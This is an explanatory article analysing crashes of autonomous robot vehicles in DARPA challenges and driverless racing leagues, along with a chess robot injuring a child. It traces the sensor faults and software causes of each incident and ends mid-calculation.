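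Rasmussen, Stewart and colleagues, in *Alice*, the team's own paper, blame a combination of sensing and control problems. Cremean (2006), in *System Architectures and Environment Modeling for High-Speed Autonomous Navigation*, a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, gives the sequence:

- **About 4 minutes after the start:** two laser scanners that covered the middle distance fail. The software can't reset them, and the van carries on.
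- **30 minutes:** power lines interfere with the satellite signal. The van relies increasingly on its motion sensors, and its position estimate drifts.
- **31 minutes:** new satellite readings disagree with the estimate, so the van stops and corrects it by about 4 metres. After a few seconds, the software wrongly concludes that the correction is complete, and the van sets off again.
- **32 minutes:** the van hits the barrier at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

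Murray (2006), who led the team, explains that the satellite receiver was reporting large errors, so the software gave its readings little weight and the estimated position moved slowly towards the true one. Because the estimate was changing so slowly, the software treated it as settled while it was still wrong.

The van was driving about 8 degrees west of south, but its software estimated that it was heading almost due south along the permitted corridor. An 8-degree error puts a vehicle about 4 metres off to the side after 30 metres. The long-range scanner detected the barriers, but the software put them in the wrong place on its map. The middle-range scanners were not working, so the van had to rely on a scanner that reached only 3 metres.

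The van needed about 7 metres to stop, according to the stopping formula used earlier with a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s². It could have stopped within 3 metres only if it had been travelling at about 3.5 m/s or less. A speed limit that applied whenever the middle-range scanners failed might therefore have prevented the crash. Cremean lists the lack of any such system-level response as a contributing cause.

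Less than a second before impact, the map showed two parallel rows of barriers where there was only one, because the long-range and short-range scanners gave conflicting readings. Comparing the readings would have exposed the error, but too late for the car to stop. DARPA's pause command came at almost the same moment as the impact.

The van's strength probably made the incident more dangerous for other people. Its heavy front bumper protected it as it drove over the barrier, whereas a weaker vehicle might have stopped there, further from the reporters. Before the qualifying event, Caltech had driven Alice more than 300 miles autonomously in the desert. During that testing, Alice crashed into a low rocky wall in a week when team members were riding in the van four at a time.

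### Seven incidents in six hours

In the 2007 Urban Challenge, the 11 robots also had to deal with each other. Each had to drive about 60 miles in three missions, surrounded by human-driven traffic. Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots during the six-hour race:

| Time into race | Robots | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 00 min | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet met the other two while in the oncoming lane | Officials used pauses to let them pass |
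| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben moved into the lane where Knight Rider had stopped | Officials paused Ben in time |
| 2 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned across Talos's path | Talos braked, and officials paused both |
| 3 h 00 min | Caroline, Talos | The cars drove towards each other in an open area | Collision |
| 4 h 00 min | Odin, Talos | Both entered a junction at once | Talos braked and swerved |
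| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | Talos tried to pass Skynet at a junction | Collision |
| 5 h 20 min | Talos, Ben | Talos turned across Ben's path | Ben stopped |

Talos, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's (MIT) converted Land Rover, appears in five of the seven incidents. Fletcher and colleagues, who came from the MIT and Cornell teams, compiled the list from the webcast and vehicle logs, so they may have missed close calls between other teams' robots away from the cameras. The count therefore isn't good evidence that Talos was the most dangerous robot in the race.

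McBride and colleagues, who built XAV-250, used the number of finishers to estimate how often a robot failed. If failures occur at random at a constant rate α per mile, the chance of completing x miles is

P = e^(−αx), so α = −ln(P)/x

In 2005, 5 of 23 robots completed 132 miles, which gives one failure every 87 miles. In 2007, 6 of 11 completed 60 miles, which gives one every 99 miles. American drivers at the time averaged about 1.1 million miles between injuries.

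This comparison is very rough. A robot stuck behind a bush counts as a failure, but the collision between Skynet and Talos doesn't, because both robots went on to finish. Officials also kept some robots in the race by pausing them before they hit something. But even if the comparison is off by a factor of a hundred, the robots are still far behind.

### How Skynet came to move forward

Skynet and Talos collided where a single-lane road joined the course's main circuit. Skynet, Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe, arrived first with its chase vehicle behind it. Skynet pulled out, stopped, reversed, edged forward and stopped again. It moved forward again just as Talos was passing on its left.

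Cornell's software represented each lane as a shape with straight edges, drawn from DARPA's waypoints. On a sharp turn, the shape left out part of the real lane, and at this turn concrete barriers took up much of the space inside the shape. The planner normally rejected paths outside the shape. It calculated a new path ten times a second, and small variations in the laser readings could make the turn look clear in one calculation and blocked in the next, so Cornell's car, Skynet, kept tapping its brakes. The narrow shape also forced the car close to the barriers, where its sensors produced more false readings.

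One of these errors lasted longer. The software assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, which created a phantom obstacle in the lane, and Skynet braked hard. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the planner had declared the lane blocked and started a recovery routine:

1. Skynet reversed almost to the stop line to line up for the turn again.
2. It moved forward, this time ignoring small obstacles.
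3. When the turn looked blocked again, the software removed the lane boundaries as a limit on its path.
4. The turn still looked blocked. The routine did not allow a second reverse, in case the car got into an endless loop, so the software started a timer and waited.

If nothing had changed for several minutes, the software would have reset its map. Instead, a chance variation in the laser readings made the path look clear, and Skynet drove forward.

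Skynet's software failed to respond to Talos because Talos was outside the lane shape, where the traffic monitor ignored it, and wasn't yet blocking Skynet's planned path. The recovery routine had stopped using the lane boundaries to limit Skynet's own movements, but the software still used them to decide which cars to monitor. A routine that lets a car leave its lane should also make it check a wider area for traffic.

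Skynet's side sensors gave little information about Talos's position and none about its speed. Skynet's front scanners began tracking Talos as a moving object only a second before impact.

### Why Talos tried to pass

Talos was in a position to pass only because of a programming error. Its software had drawn the lane 3 metres too wide on the left, so the car drove around Skynet's chase vehicle as though it were parked at the roadside. With the correct width, Talos would have had to wait behind it.

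MIT's software divided obstacles into static and moving ones without trying to recognise vehicles, and it marked an area ahead of each moving obstacle as off limits. An obstacle counted as moving only if it was travelling at 3 m/s (11 km/h) or more. MIT's team set the threshold this high because stationary objects can appear to move as the car's viewpoint changes. For example, if a laser scanner picks up a small patch of wall through a gap, the visible patch shifts as the car drives past, much as a moving vehicle would.

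Talos's software treated objects moving slower than 3 m/s as fixed. Skynet was moving at 1.5 m/s, so the software updated Skynet's position as it advanced but did not predict where it would go next. An object moving at just under 3 m/s could travel nearly 9 metres in three seconds without Talos's planner allowing for any of that movement. If Skynet had been moving faster than the threshold, Talos would have given way, as it had to Odin half an hour earlier.

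Talos planned a path between Skynet on its right and the lane boundary on its left. It then had to turn right to line up with the lane on the main circuit. Skynet's movement closed the gap:

| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1 s before | Skynet starts tracking Talos as a moving object |
| 0.55 s before | Talos loses its last workable path and starts an emergency stop |
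| About 0.5 s before | Talos is now too close for Skynet to sense correctly, so Skynet's software assumes it is holding its speed and direction |
| 0.4 s before | Talos is coasting, and officials pause it |
| Impact | Talos is moving at 1.5 m/s |
| 0.75 s after | Talos comes to rest |

Talos's emergency plan reduced its speed but kept the steering from its last workable path, so the car kept turning towards Skynet as it slowed. Braking at 5 m/s² from 2 m/s takes 0.4 seconds. Talos could therefore have stopped before the impact if its brakes had taken full effect within 0.15 seconds after the car lost its path, although Skynet could still have driven into it.

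The cars suffered only minor scrapes. At its top speed in the race, 25 mph (11 m/s), Talos would have had about 55 times as much kinetic energy as it did at impact.

### Two sets of assumptions

Talos and Skynet crashed because each car behaved in a way that the other's software didn't allow for. Each could probably have got through the junction without the other. Talos would have passed Skynet if Skynet had stayed still, and Skynet would have completed its turn, after some hesitation, if nothing had been on its left.

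The teams had dealt with unreliable sensor readings in different ways. The software in Cornell's car, Skynet, sometimes detected obstacles that weren't there, which made the car stop and creep forward. MIT's car, Talos, used a threshold that filtered out such slow movement even when it was real. Skynet's fault would normally only have delayed it, but became dangerous in combination with Talos's.

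MIT's team stopped classifying vehicles because of an error in a June 2007 test. Until then, its software had classified them by size and position. In the test, the software briefly lost track of a car at a junction and gave it a new identity number when it reappeared. The software then treated the car as a new arrival, so Talos, MIT's robot car, went ahead out of turn. Dropping the classification fixed this problem, but Talos could no longer tell a waiting car from a concrete block.

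Human drivers generally avoid crossing in front of an occupied car, even when it is stopped. They also use eye contact to work out who will move. DARPA's traffic drivers couldn't make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels. Skynet and Talos had no equivalent way to predict each other's movements.

Testing didn't reveal the problem either. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, MIT's account of Talos by Leonard, How and colleagues, explains that the team's simulator included only traffic that followed preset paths. The team considered running Talos's software against itself but didn't have time. The real car had generally coped well with human drivers, but their behaviour was a poor guide to how another robot would move at a junction.

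### Recovery routines that drop safety limits

Skynet's recovery routine was not unusual. Talos had a longer one, which relaxed more limits the longer the car went without making progress:

| Time without progress | What the software allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 s | Passing, and a margin around obstacles of 15 cm instead of 30 cm |
| 15 s | Reversing |
| 20 s | No margin around obstacles |
| 30 s | Driving over kerbs, if other routes were worse |
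| 80 s | Ignoring the required distance from stationary obstacles |
| 160 s | Ignoring the required distance from moving obstacles, and ignoring lanes completely |
| 240 s | Restarting nearly all the programs |

The timer ran more slowly when the planner had found a path, so some steps could take longer. After 160 seconds, the software also stopped checking part of the car's outline for collisions. When the car was moving forward, for example, it skipped the part behind the rear axle, although the back of a turning car can still hit something. Leonard and colleagues say that the routine never relaxed obstacle detection enough for Talos to drive into a clearly visible obstacle.

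The order of these steps is questionable. The margin around obstacles fell to zero after 20 seconds, but the software didn't drop the lane limits completely until 160 seconds. Staying in lane matters when there is oncoming traffic, but a car with no margin has no room for a position error or for an obstacle that starts to move. On an empty or one-way road, relaxing the lane limits first would be safer.

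Talos did need some way to get moving again, because a kerb that wasn't there could otherwise have ended its race. On a steep gravel road, its software repeatedly mistook the shape of the road surface for kerbs, and the car often sat still for 30 seconds until the routine allowed it to drive over them.

The same routine caused trouble when the obstacle was real. In one qualifying run, Talos stopped at a line of traffic barrels that closed the road, then drove around them once the software relaxed its limits. In a later run, the relaxed limits allowed a route over kerbs and behind DARPA's observation tent, and officials intervened. The software could not reliably distinguish a sensor error from a closed road.

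Alice, a van, had a similar problem in 2005. During its first qualifying run, its position estimate drifted in a tunnel until the software placed it outside the permitted corridor. The software then reversed the van repeatedly, which took it outside the real corridor, and DARPA paused it. Another recovery mode let Alice drive through an obstacle shown on its map after stopping in front of it. Alice briefly used this mode on false obstacles shortly before its crash in the final, but was not using it when it hit the barrier.

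One central program managed these responses on Alice. *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge* (Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2008) criticises this design because such a program takes on so many jobs that it becomes unmanageable and prone to errors. The paper cites the 2005 failure in support, but several programs using the same wrong position estimate would probably have failed too.

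### What the logs say about competitive pressure

Skynet's log is strong evidence that its recovery routine contributed to the collision with Talos. The routine made the car reverse and then retry the turn with fewer limits. It ran ten times during the race, so its activation was not unusual. Talos's recovery routine was not active during the collision.

The logs can't show whether the teams wrote these routines to win. A delivery robot with no rivals would also need a way past phantom obstacles. Competition may have made the teams less willing to let their cars stop and wait for help, because the robots were being timed. This is a reasonable inference from the rules, but no one tested it by running the same cars without a time limit.

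There is better evidence that the contests influenced other safety decisions. The night before a qualifying test, MIT's team reviewed the gap in traffic that Talos needed before it would merge and raised it from 8 to 13 seconds, partly because of a fault correction. Talos drove safely but completed only 7 laps in 24 minutes. After this slow result, the team accepted a smaller safety margin, cutting the gap to 9 seconds, which was still above the original 8. It also let the planner prepare a path while the car waited. On the next attempt, Talos completed 10 laps in 12 minutes.

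In 2005, the University of Florida team planned speeds of up to 24 mph, faster than its car could reliably drive. The car left the road and placed 18th of 23. The team's project manager said afterwards that the car might have completed the course at 16 mph, but that he hadn't wanted to start "knowing we weren't going to win". Speed may have contributed to the car leaving the road, but the cause was still unknown when he spoke.

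### The earlier collision with Caroline

Talos had hit another robot, a German team's car called Caroline, 90 minutes before it collided with Skynet. Caroline was standing near the exit of an open area that Talos was crossing. It then drove slowly towards Talos, whose software treated it as a fixed object and planned a path between it and a fence. Talos kept recalculating the path as Caroline advanced, then made an emergency stop too late to avoid contact. Caroline retired from the race soon afterwards.

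An hour before that collision, Caroline had turned left across Talos's path at a junction. That time, Talos's software classed Caroline as a moving obstacle, predicted its path and started an emergency stop before officials paused both cars. The comparison is imperfect because the layouts were different, but it supports the explanation that Talos had particular trouble with slow-moving cars.

Caroline's part in the collision is less clear. Leonard and colleagues had Talos's log but didn't know why Caroline kept advancing or why it didn't use the free space on the other side of Talos. The study of the Skynet collision used both cars' logs. Investigators with only one log can easily mistake one car's fault for the whole cause.

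Talos continued the race with its 3 m/s threshold unchanged. If officials had held the car until MIT's team examined its log, the second collision might not have happened.

### Would the proposed remedies have prevented the crash?

Correcting the lane-width error would have prevented the collision with Skynet, because Talos would have stayed behind the chase vehicle. Fletcher and colleagues regard the error as an ordinary bug that more thorough testing could have caught. But correcting it would not have helped Talos recognise other slow-moving cars, so they also propose broader changes.

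One way to prevent such collisions is for vehicles to transmit their intentions to each other. If Skynet had identified itself as an active car trying to turn, Talos could have kept its distance, which would probably have prevented their crash. Transmitting a planned path would have been less useful, because Skynet didn't have one for much of the time. Fletcher and colleagues also point out that some vehicles wouldn't have the equipment, that an enemy could block the signals in a war and that the data could be wrong. For example, Alice's software corrected its position by about 9.5 metres after its crash, so any position it had transmitted just before impact could have been wrong by a similar distance.

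If Talos had explicitly recognised vehicles, it could have left more space in front of and behind Skynet. When Fletcher and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recordings, it found both Skynet and its chase vehicle, but only in some of the images, and it misclassified trees and other clutter as vehicles. With more consistent detection, Talos might well have avoided the crash, but it would still have needed to distinguish a waiting car from a parked one. Some other teams' software recorded whether a stationary object had moved before, which would have helped Talos only if it had registered Skynet's earlier movements.

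Fletcher and colleagues also suggest that an emergency plan should prioritize avoiding a collision over staying in lane. This might have softened the impact, but Talos had only 0.55 seconds and about a metre to change course. Giving clearance a higher priority earlier would have helped more, because the main circuit was one-way and had enough room for Talos to take a wider path around Skynet.

Better maps could have supported that decision by showing that there would be no oncoming traffic. A more accurate outline of the turn might also have kept Skynet from getting stuck. But cars that rely on such maps are safe only if the maps are accurate and up to date, and a temporary barrier can quickly make a map outdated.

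Leonard and colleagues recommend simulations in which several autonomous vehicles drive against each other. Running Talos against copies of itself might have exposed its trouble with slow-moving cars, but it would not have reproduced Skynet's phantom obstacles. The teams would have had to test their software together to find the combination of these two problems before the race.

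## Why do driverless racing cars crash?

Most of the well-documented racing crashes began with a bad number, a lost connection or a wrong assumption about grip, and few with a reckless attack on a rival. The car was often alone on the track, and its safety software reacted too late or made things worse. In each of A2RL's last two races, by contrast, a car slowed abruptly and another ran into it.

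### Wrong assumptions about grip

The most thorough public account of a driverless racing crash comes from the team whose car crashed. Betz, Heilmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving*, explain how TUM's car left the track at Modena, Italy, in May 2019, during qualifying for a Roborace race. The 1,160 kg electric car was running alone, with nobody inside.

A tyre has a limited amount of grip, and braking and cornering have to share it. TUM's software planned each lap with this rule:

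(|aₓ| / aₓ,max)^b + (|a_y| / a_y,max)^b ≤ 1

Here aₓ is braking or forward acceleration, a_y is cornering acceleration, and b is a number between 1 and 2 that sets how the two combine. The harder a car corners, the less it may brake. The team had found a limit of 13.5 m/s² in each direction, then multiplied it by a scale factor of 0.925 for the timed lap and 0.8 for the next lap, which was meant to cool the brakes and tyres.

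The gentler setting caused the crash. The software was supposed to switch factors at the finish line, but it switched at the end of its track map instead. At Modena, that point was about 170 metres past the line, close to the first corner, and the car had reached 198 km/h by then. Slowing from 198 to 65 km/h takes about 108 metres at the higher factor. At the lower, gentler one it takes about 125 metres, and the car no longer had room for the extra 17.

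As the car turned in, cornering used more and more of the permitted grip, until none was left for braking. The car stopped slowing at about 100 km/h, although it had slowed to 65 km/h on the previous lap. Cornering acceleration rises with the square of speed, so following the same line at the higher speed would have required about 2.4 times as much. The real tyres could have braked harder earlier in the corner, but the lower grip setting prevented it. The car slid across the gravel and hit a tyre barrier at about 60 km/h, which destroyed nearly all of its left side.

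TUM's software always had an emergency path ready, but it calculated that path with the same reduced limits. Those limits were there because of a quick fix at the previous event, where the software had struggled to follow another car. The controller also switched to the emergency path only after the car had strayed 3 metres from its line, when there was no longer room to stop. Engineers could watch the data and abort the run, but at 198 km/h the car covered 55 metres every second.

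Afterwards the team let the emergency plan use the tyres' full grip and halved the 3-metre threshold. The controller now checks that each plan is physically possible and that the emergency plan ends with the car stopped. These checks are probably the most useful change, because checking a plan is much easier than producing one and can catch mistakes nobody anticipated.

Indiana University's car lost control in April 2025 because its brakes did less than the software had ordered. Jardali, Pushp and colleagues (2025), in *From Zero to High-Speed Racing*, were testing anti-lock brakes on a road course in Las Vegas. Such brakes compare the car's speed V with the speed of the tyre's surface, ωR:

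slip = (V − ωR) / V

Slip is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. The system should ease the brakes just enough to keep slip at its best value, but the team had tuned it badly, and the car reached a corner much too fast and its front tyres slid. The gear program then shifted down, which made the rear tyres slip, while the steering program turned the wheels further to get back to the planned line. The car spun completely, and a safety check applied the brakes.

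Each program's response made sense for its own task, but together they turned a slide into a spin, because the gear program had no information about the slide and the steering program didn't account for the tyres having run out of grip. The team is working on a single controller for speed and steering, which should help if it models the tyres accurately.

### Invalid commands and lost connections

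In October 2020, a Roborace car run by a team from the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology in Switzerland accelerated away from the start, turned right and hit a concrete wall. *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) reports an explanation that one of the team's engineers posted online. Roborace's procedure required a person to drive the car to the start line, and during that lap the steering command became "NaN" ("not a number"), the result of a calculation such as zero divided by zero. The steering then locked fully to the right. When officials gave the car permission to drive, the throttle worked normally.

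The team's checks for bad values handled only valid numbers. In most programming languages, testing whether NaN ("not a number") is greater than a limit returns "false", so a check that rejects commands above the limit lets NaN through. A check that accepts only commands between two limits blocks it. The invalid value appeared on the team's screens among about 1,500 others, but the operators relied on a few warning indicators, which were all green.

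This crash was easier to prevent than most. The car was at the start line with its wheels turned, so the software could have compared the steering angle with the planned path before releasing the throttle. Roborace could also have required every car to steer left and right on command before the start.

A year later, at the first Indy Autonomous Challenge final, Politecnico di Milano's team, PoliMOVE, crashed ten seconds after reaching 252 km/h, the fastest speed of the event. According to Politecnico di Milano's *Indy Autonomous Challenge*, the engine's control unit lost its connection to the unit that controlled the steering and brakes, and the car hit the guard rail. The team's head, Sergio Savaresi, said there was nothing the team could have done, but also that it had taken more risks with speed than the other teams. Speed made the impact worse, but it may not have caused the fault, since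 a bad connection can also fail at low speed.

Indiana's car crashed at Indianapolis because a heartbeat signal, a counter that had to reach the low-level electronics regularly, arrived late. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) explains that the signal was delayed because the software passing messages between the car's programs froze intermittently. As designed, the electronics then applied the brakes and held the last steering command, while the car was leaving a corner. The car had reached a top speed of 206 km/h after only 11 hours of practice.

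Holding the steering angle fixed is dangerous at the end of a corner because the car keeps turning where the track straightens. If the steering is set for a curve with a radius of 250 metres, a car travelling at 206 km/h will be about 6.5 metres away from a straight line after one second. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, TUM's 2024 car sets its steering straight in the worst emergencies. This would have suited that moment better, but it could send a car off the track in the middle of a corner. A low-level unit that stored the next few seconds of the planned path could follow the track while braking, even if the main computer froze.

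TUM uses that harsh response only when the car can no longer drive itself safely. For lesser faults, the car either stops while planning a new path or follows its last safe emergency path. The car in *er.autopilot 1.0* also grades its response by how far it is from its planned position or direction. A small error lowers its target speed, a larger one sets the target to zero, and the largest triggers hard braking that overrides the controller. These graded responses keep a brief fault from causing a violent stop, as long as the thresholds leave enough room to act.

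### Bad position data and wrong predictions

Cars had problems even when running alone at the first A2RL event, in Abu Dhabi in April 2024. *In the first Autonomous Racing League race, the struggle was real*, from *The Verge*, covers the time trials and includes footage of a car jerking left, then right, then stopping. One car hit a wall and damaged a front wheel, and another nearly hit one after losing track of its position.

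Hoffmann and colleagues report that satellite signals were missing on several parts of the circuit. Even small errors in the estimated direction can make a car swerve. Jardali and colleagues found that their satellite-based estimate jumped up to three times a lap, by about 2 degrees each time. An error of that size moves a point 60 metres ahead about 2 metres to the side, so the controller steers to correct a problem that doesn't exist. TUM reduced its dependence on satellites by matching laser and radar readings to a map made in advance.

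Every session started on cold tyres, which made the cars harder to control, and the teams could not intervene during official runs. TUM had measured grip at different tyre temperatures and used the measurements in its plans, so its car could go faster on cool tyres than its rivals. Some of the spins probably happened because other teams had less of this data.

TUM crashed into a rival in the duels before the final. Its software forecast other cars' movements by comparing them with an ideal lap. If a rival was doing 95 per cent of the ideal speed, the software predicted that it would continue at 95 per cent, slowing for corners in the usual places. TUM's software had planned to follow the rival through a corner, but the rival braked early and TUM's car ran into it.

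Early braking closes a gap quickly. If both cars slow from speed v to speed c at the same rate, but the leader starts t seconds earlier, the gap shrinks by

(v − c)·t

If two cars slow from 60 to 25 m/s and the one behind brakes half a second later, the gap between them shrinks by 17.5 metres. Before the final, the TUM team simulated many overtaking situations to choose safer settings. For that, it needed only a prediction that allowed for a rival slower than its own car, not better sensors.

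Early in the final, two cars stopped behind a stranded leader because overtaking was banned, which was a problem of interpretation, not control. On the last lap, the new leader, Unimore (the team of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia), slowed too. Unimore says that an electronic fault "blinded" the car for a few moments and that the software set its target speed to zero. Two rivals passed it. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the move that won TUM the race as an overtake on the inside of a corner. Both accounts may be true, but neither includes how much Unimore had already slowed.

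### The November 2025 final

Unimore was leading again in the six-car final of November 2025, having passed TUM at more than 200 km/h. Motor283's *A2RL season two finale in Abu Dhabi shows fast AI progress* reports that the car of the German team Constructor stopped suddenly in a corner, and that Unimore brushed it while trying to avoid it and had to retire. Particle.news' *TUM Retains A2RL Crown After Backmarker Collision Reshapes Yas Marina Final*, a summary of other reports, says Constructor's car was slowing, not stopped. The two also differ on the officials' response, with Motor283 mentioning a long yellow-flag period and Particle.news a red flag.

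Without Constructor's logs, nobody outside the team can tell whether its car stopped on purpose. Whatever the reason, a stopped car is especially dangerous in a corner, where approaching cars need more distance to brake. Suppose an approaching car is travelling at 40 m/s, starts braking after half a second and has tyres that can provide 15 m/s² in total. On a straight it would need 73 metres to stop. If cornering uses 80 per cent of the grip, TUM's rule with b = 2 leaves 60 per cent for braking, or 9 m/s², and the car needs 109 metres. A wall or a bend may hide the stopped car until the approaching car is closer than that.

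The following car's sensors may not detect a rival that has stopped. Jardali and colleagues' radar program removes stationary objects because most of them are walls and other parts of the surroundings, so it also removes stopped cars. The team added a check that recognises when a car is coming to a stop, and planned to use laser scanners to find cars that had already stopped. But the laser program took more than a second to produce a result on the car's own computer, which is too slow for racing. MIT's Talos had a similar weakness in 2007, when it treated slow-moving cars as fixed objects. There is no evidence that Unimore's software had the same flaw, and its attempt to avoid Constructor suggests that it detected the car.

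### The crash at Imola

Four cars started the 12-lap race at Imola on 5 September 2026, after TUM dropped out before the rolling start. Unimore led and set the fastest lap, at 1 minute 40 seconds, according to EVs & Beyond's *Five cars, no drivers*. PoliMOVE followed closely and reached 252.3 km/h, the top speed of the race. Then Unimore slowed abruptly and PoliMOVE hit it from behind. Both cars were out, and Kinetiz, a team from the United Arab Emirates that had started fourth, won.

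Autonomous Vehicle International attributes Unimore's halt only to a technical issue. Martins (2026) gives more detail in *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros* but doesn't name a source. He writes that Unimore lost the data from its laser scanners and radar, could no longer determine its position accurately, and made a safety stop at about 1 g (9.8 m/s²). PoliMOVE, 1.5 seconds behind, detected Unimore and began evasive action, but Martins says it lacked the time and space to avoid a crash.

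That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose that both cars were doing 200 km/h (55.6 m/s) when Unimore began braking:

- Unimore's stopping distance: 55.6² ÷ (2 × 9.8) ≈ 158 metres
- Gap between the cars: 55.6 × 1.5 ≈ 83 metres
- Total distance available to PoliMOVE: about 241 metres

After a half-second delay, PoliMOVE could have stopped in that distance by braking at 7.2 m/s². EVs & Beyond reports that it was less than a second behind, but even with a one-second gap it would have needed to brake at only 8.3 m/s². Hoffmann and colleagues recorded accelerations of around 20 m/s² in the league's 2024 car.

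Something else must have used up the margin. The crash happened at Rivazza, a sequence of corners where cars have to brake anyway, so Unimore's safety stop may at first have looked like normal braking. PoliMOVE may have had little grip left because it was already turning, or it may have tried to drive around Unimore instead of stopping. PoliMOVE's logs could show which of these happened, which matters because better sensors won't help if the software detected the car in time but misjudged what it was going to do.

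### Does a car that stops for safety endanger the one behind?

Here is what happened in the reported cases where a car slowed or stopped with rivals on the track:

| Race | Why the car slowed or stopped | Gap to the next car | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2RL final, April 2024, early | Spin | Not known | One car passed, two stopped behind |
| A2RL final, April 2024, last lap | Electronic fault, target speed set to zero | Not known | Two cars passed |
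| Indianapolis final, 2024 | Lost satellite position | 25 m, or 0.4 s | The car behind stopped without contact |
| A2RL final, November 2025 | Not known | Not known | Collision |
| Imola, September 2026 | Lost laser and radar data | 1.5 s or less | Collision |

The danger is real, but these cases can't show how common it is. Only one of the two collisions reportedly resulted from a safety stop. Uneventful stops attract less attention than crashes, so there may have been many more of them. During the first A2RL time trials, for example, a car braked hard on a straight without warning, possibly after its computer failed, and nothing hit it because it was running alone.

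The Indianapolis case involved the same two teams as Imola, in the same order. According to Unimore, its car used laser scanners to navigate the corner as it stopped, and PoliMOVE stopped safely behind it. A short gap therefore doesn't make a crash inevitable. One likely reason for the difference is that cars on an oval hardly brake, so a sudden loss of speed is easy to recognise. At Imola, the car behind had to distinguish a safety stop from normal braking.

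Not stopping would also have been dangerous because, if Martins is right, Unimore could not locate itself accurately on a circuit with walls and little space beside the track. A gentler stop might have been a reasonable compromise. Braking at 5 m/s² instead of 9.8, a car doing 200 km/h needs 309 metres to stop rather than 158, which gives the car behind another 151 metres. But stopping also takes 11 seconds instead of under six, so the car has to steer for longer with poor position data.

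Jardali and colleagues simulated losses of satellite signal and found that the car's position estimate was off by no more than about half a metre after six seconds, on both straights and corners. Six seconds would cover the first half of the gentle stop. But the result comes from one team's system, which still had working wheel-speed and motion sensors.

Backup sensors make this dilemma less common. Hoffmann and colleagues say backup ways of finding the car's position let TUM complete test runs it would otherwise have had to abandon. A car that stops is unlikely to win, so teams already have a competitive reason to add backup sensors. Teams have less reason to make their stops easy for rivals to predict, so the league is better placed to ensure this, for example by requiring an automatic radio warning to nearby cars whenever a safety stop begins.

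### What has improved since 2021

Top speeds have risen only modestly, while the cars have come to race in larger groups and get much closer to human lap times:

| Event | Cars racing at once | Top speed reported | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indy Autonomous Challenge, 2021–22 | One, then two | Over 270 km/h | No human comparison |
| Indianapolis final, 2024 | Two | About 290 km/h | 19 overtakes in 30 laps |
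| A2RL, Abu Dhabi, 2024 | Four | About 250 km/h | Best lap 12 per cent slower than a professional's |
| A2RL, Abu Dhabi, 2025 | Six | Over 250 km/h | About 1.6 seconds slower than a professional |
| A2RL, Imola, 2026 | Four, after one dropped out | 252 km/h | Best lap 1 minute 40 seconds |

The 12 per cent figure comes from Politecnico di Milano's *Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League* (2024). PoliMOVE's best lap was 1 minute 57.854 seconds, nearly 13 seconds slower than that of Daniil Kvyat, the former Formula 1 driver. Hoffmann and colleagues give TUM's gap to Kvyat as less than 10 per cent. However, the qualifying lap they report was about a second slower than PoliMOVE's, so the teams probably compared themselves with different laps. Either way, a gap of about 1.6 seconds the following year was a large improvement.

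The Indy series has moved beyond ovals as well. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that in 2025 Unimore's Indy car lapped the Modena circuit in 58.3 seconds, a second faster than the previous record, set by a Lamborghini Huracán. The cars were too different for a fair comparison with human drivers, but the lap shows how much more control the software now has on a circuit with many corners.

It is unknown whether the cars have also become safer. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of crashes and the distance driven, and neither figure is public for testing, where the cars do much of their driving. A lap of Imola is 4.9 km, so the four cars in the race covered a combined distance of at most 236 km and had one collision. If collisions happen at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from one every 42 km to one every 9,300 km.

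Adding the crashes that teams describe in their papers would make the estimate less reliable, because teams can leave out embarrassing ones. Indiana's team, for example, published its practice time but not a full list of crashes and distances. The Imola teams had nine days of testing, in conditions that included rain and hail. The race collision would look like bad luck if they drove thousands of kilometres in testing without contact, but typical if they crashed several times. A2RL's 5,000 hours of simulation in 2025 can't answer this, because simulated cars don't have real sensor faults.

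The count would also have to separate different kinds of driving. A car lapping alone can't hit a rival, so a season of solo testing would lower the average crash rate even if crashes in traffic were common. A useful record would give the distance driven at different speeds and with other cars nearby, along with every safety stop, whether or not a crash followed. Betz and colleagues at TUM proposed something similar for road cars in 2019. California's reports of collisions involving self-driving cars described what had happened but not which part of the software had failed, and the team wanted companies to add that.

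## How have people been hurt or endangered by competing robots?

Barriers keep people away from racing cars, but a chess robot has to share the board with its opponent. On 19 July 2022, a chess robot at the Moscow Open trapped a seven-year-old boy's finger and, by nearly all accounts, broke it. Since then, two-legged robots, many steered by a person, have knocked over a staff member at one contest and pulled down their handlers at another.

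### A finger in a chess robot's gripper

Assembly's *How to Conduct a Robot Risk Assessment* describes the Moscow robot as a tabletop arm with six joints and a two-fingered gripper, which played three opponents at once. Because it has only one gripper, the arm captures in two trips, first removing the opponent's piece and then moving its own to the empty square. McGourty's *Chess robot breaks boy's finger* reports that the robot had cleared d1 but not yet filled it when the boy recaptured there. That put his hand where the gripper was about to go.

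The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent* (2022) describes a video in which the robot's gripper pinches the boy's finger for several seconds before a woman and three men free him. The Times of Israel's *Chess-playing robot turns violent mid-match, breaks kid’s finger* (2022) reports that the robot held the finger for 15 seconds. The boy finished the tournament with his finger in a cast, while volunteers wrote down his moves.

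The chess robot needed an interlock that kept its arm still while a hand was over the board. Universal Robots' *The recent chess robot incident should never have happened* recommends sensors that allow movement only when nobody is near, a soft gripper instead of a hard-edged one, and an arm that stops when it touches someone. Universal Robots sells arms that stop on contact, but its other suggestions don't depend on buying one.

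An arm that stops on contact might not have been enough, because a gripper can keep squeezing after the arm has stopped. The grip itself could have been much weaker. To hold a piece of mass m between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of

F = mg / (2μ)

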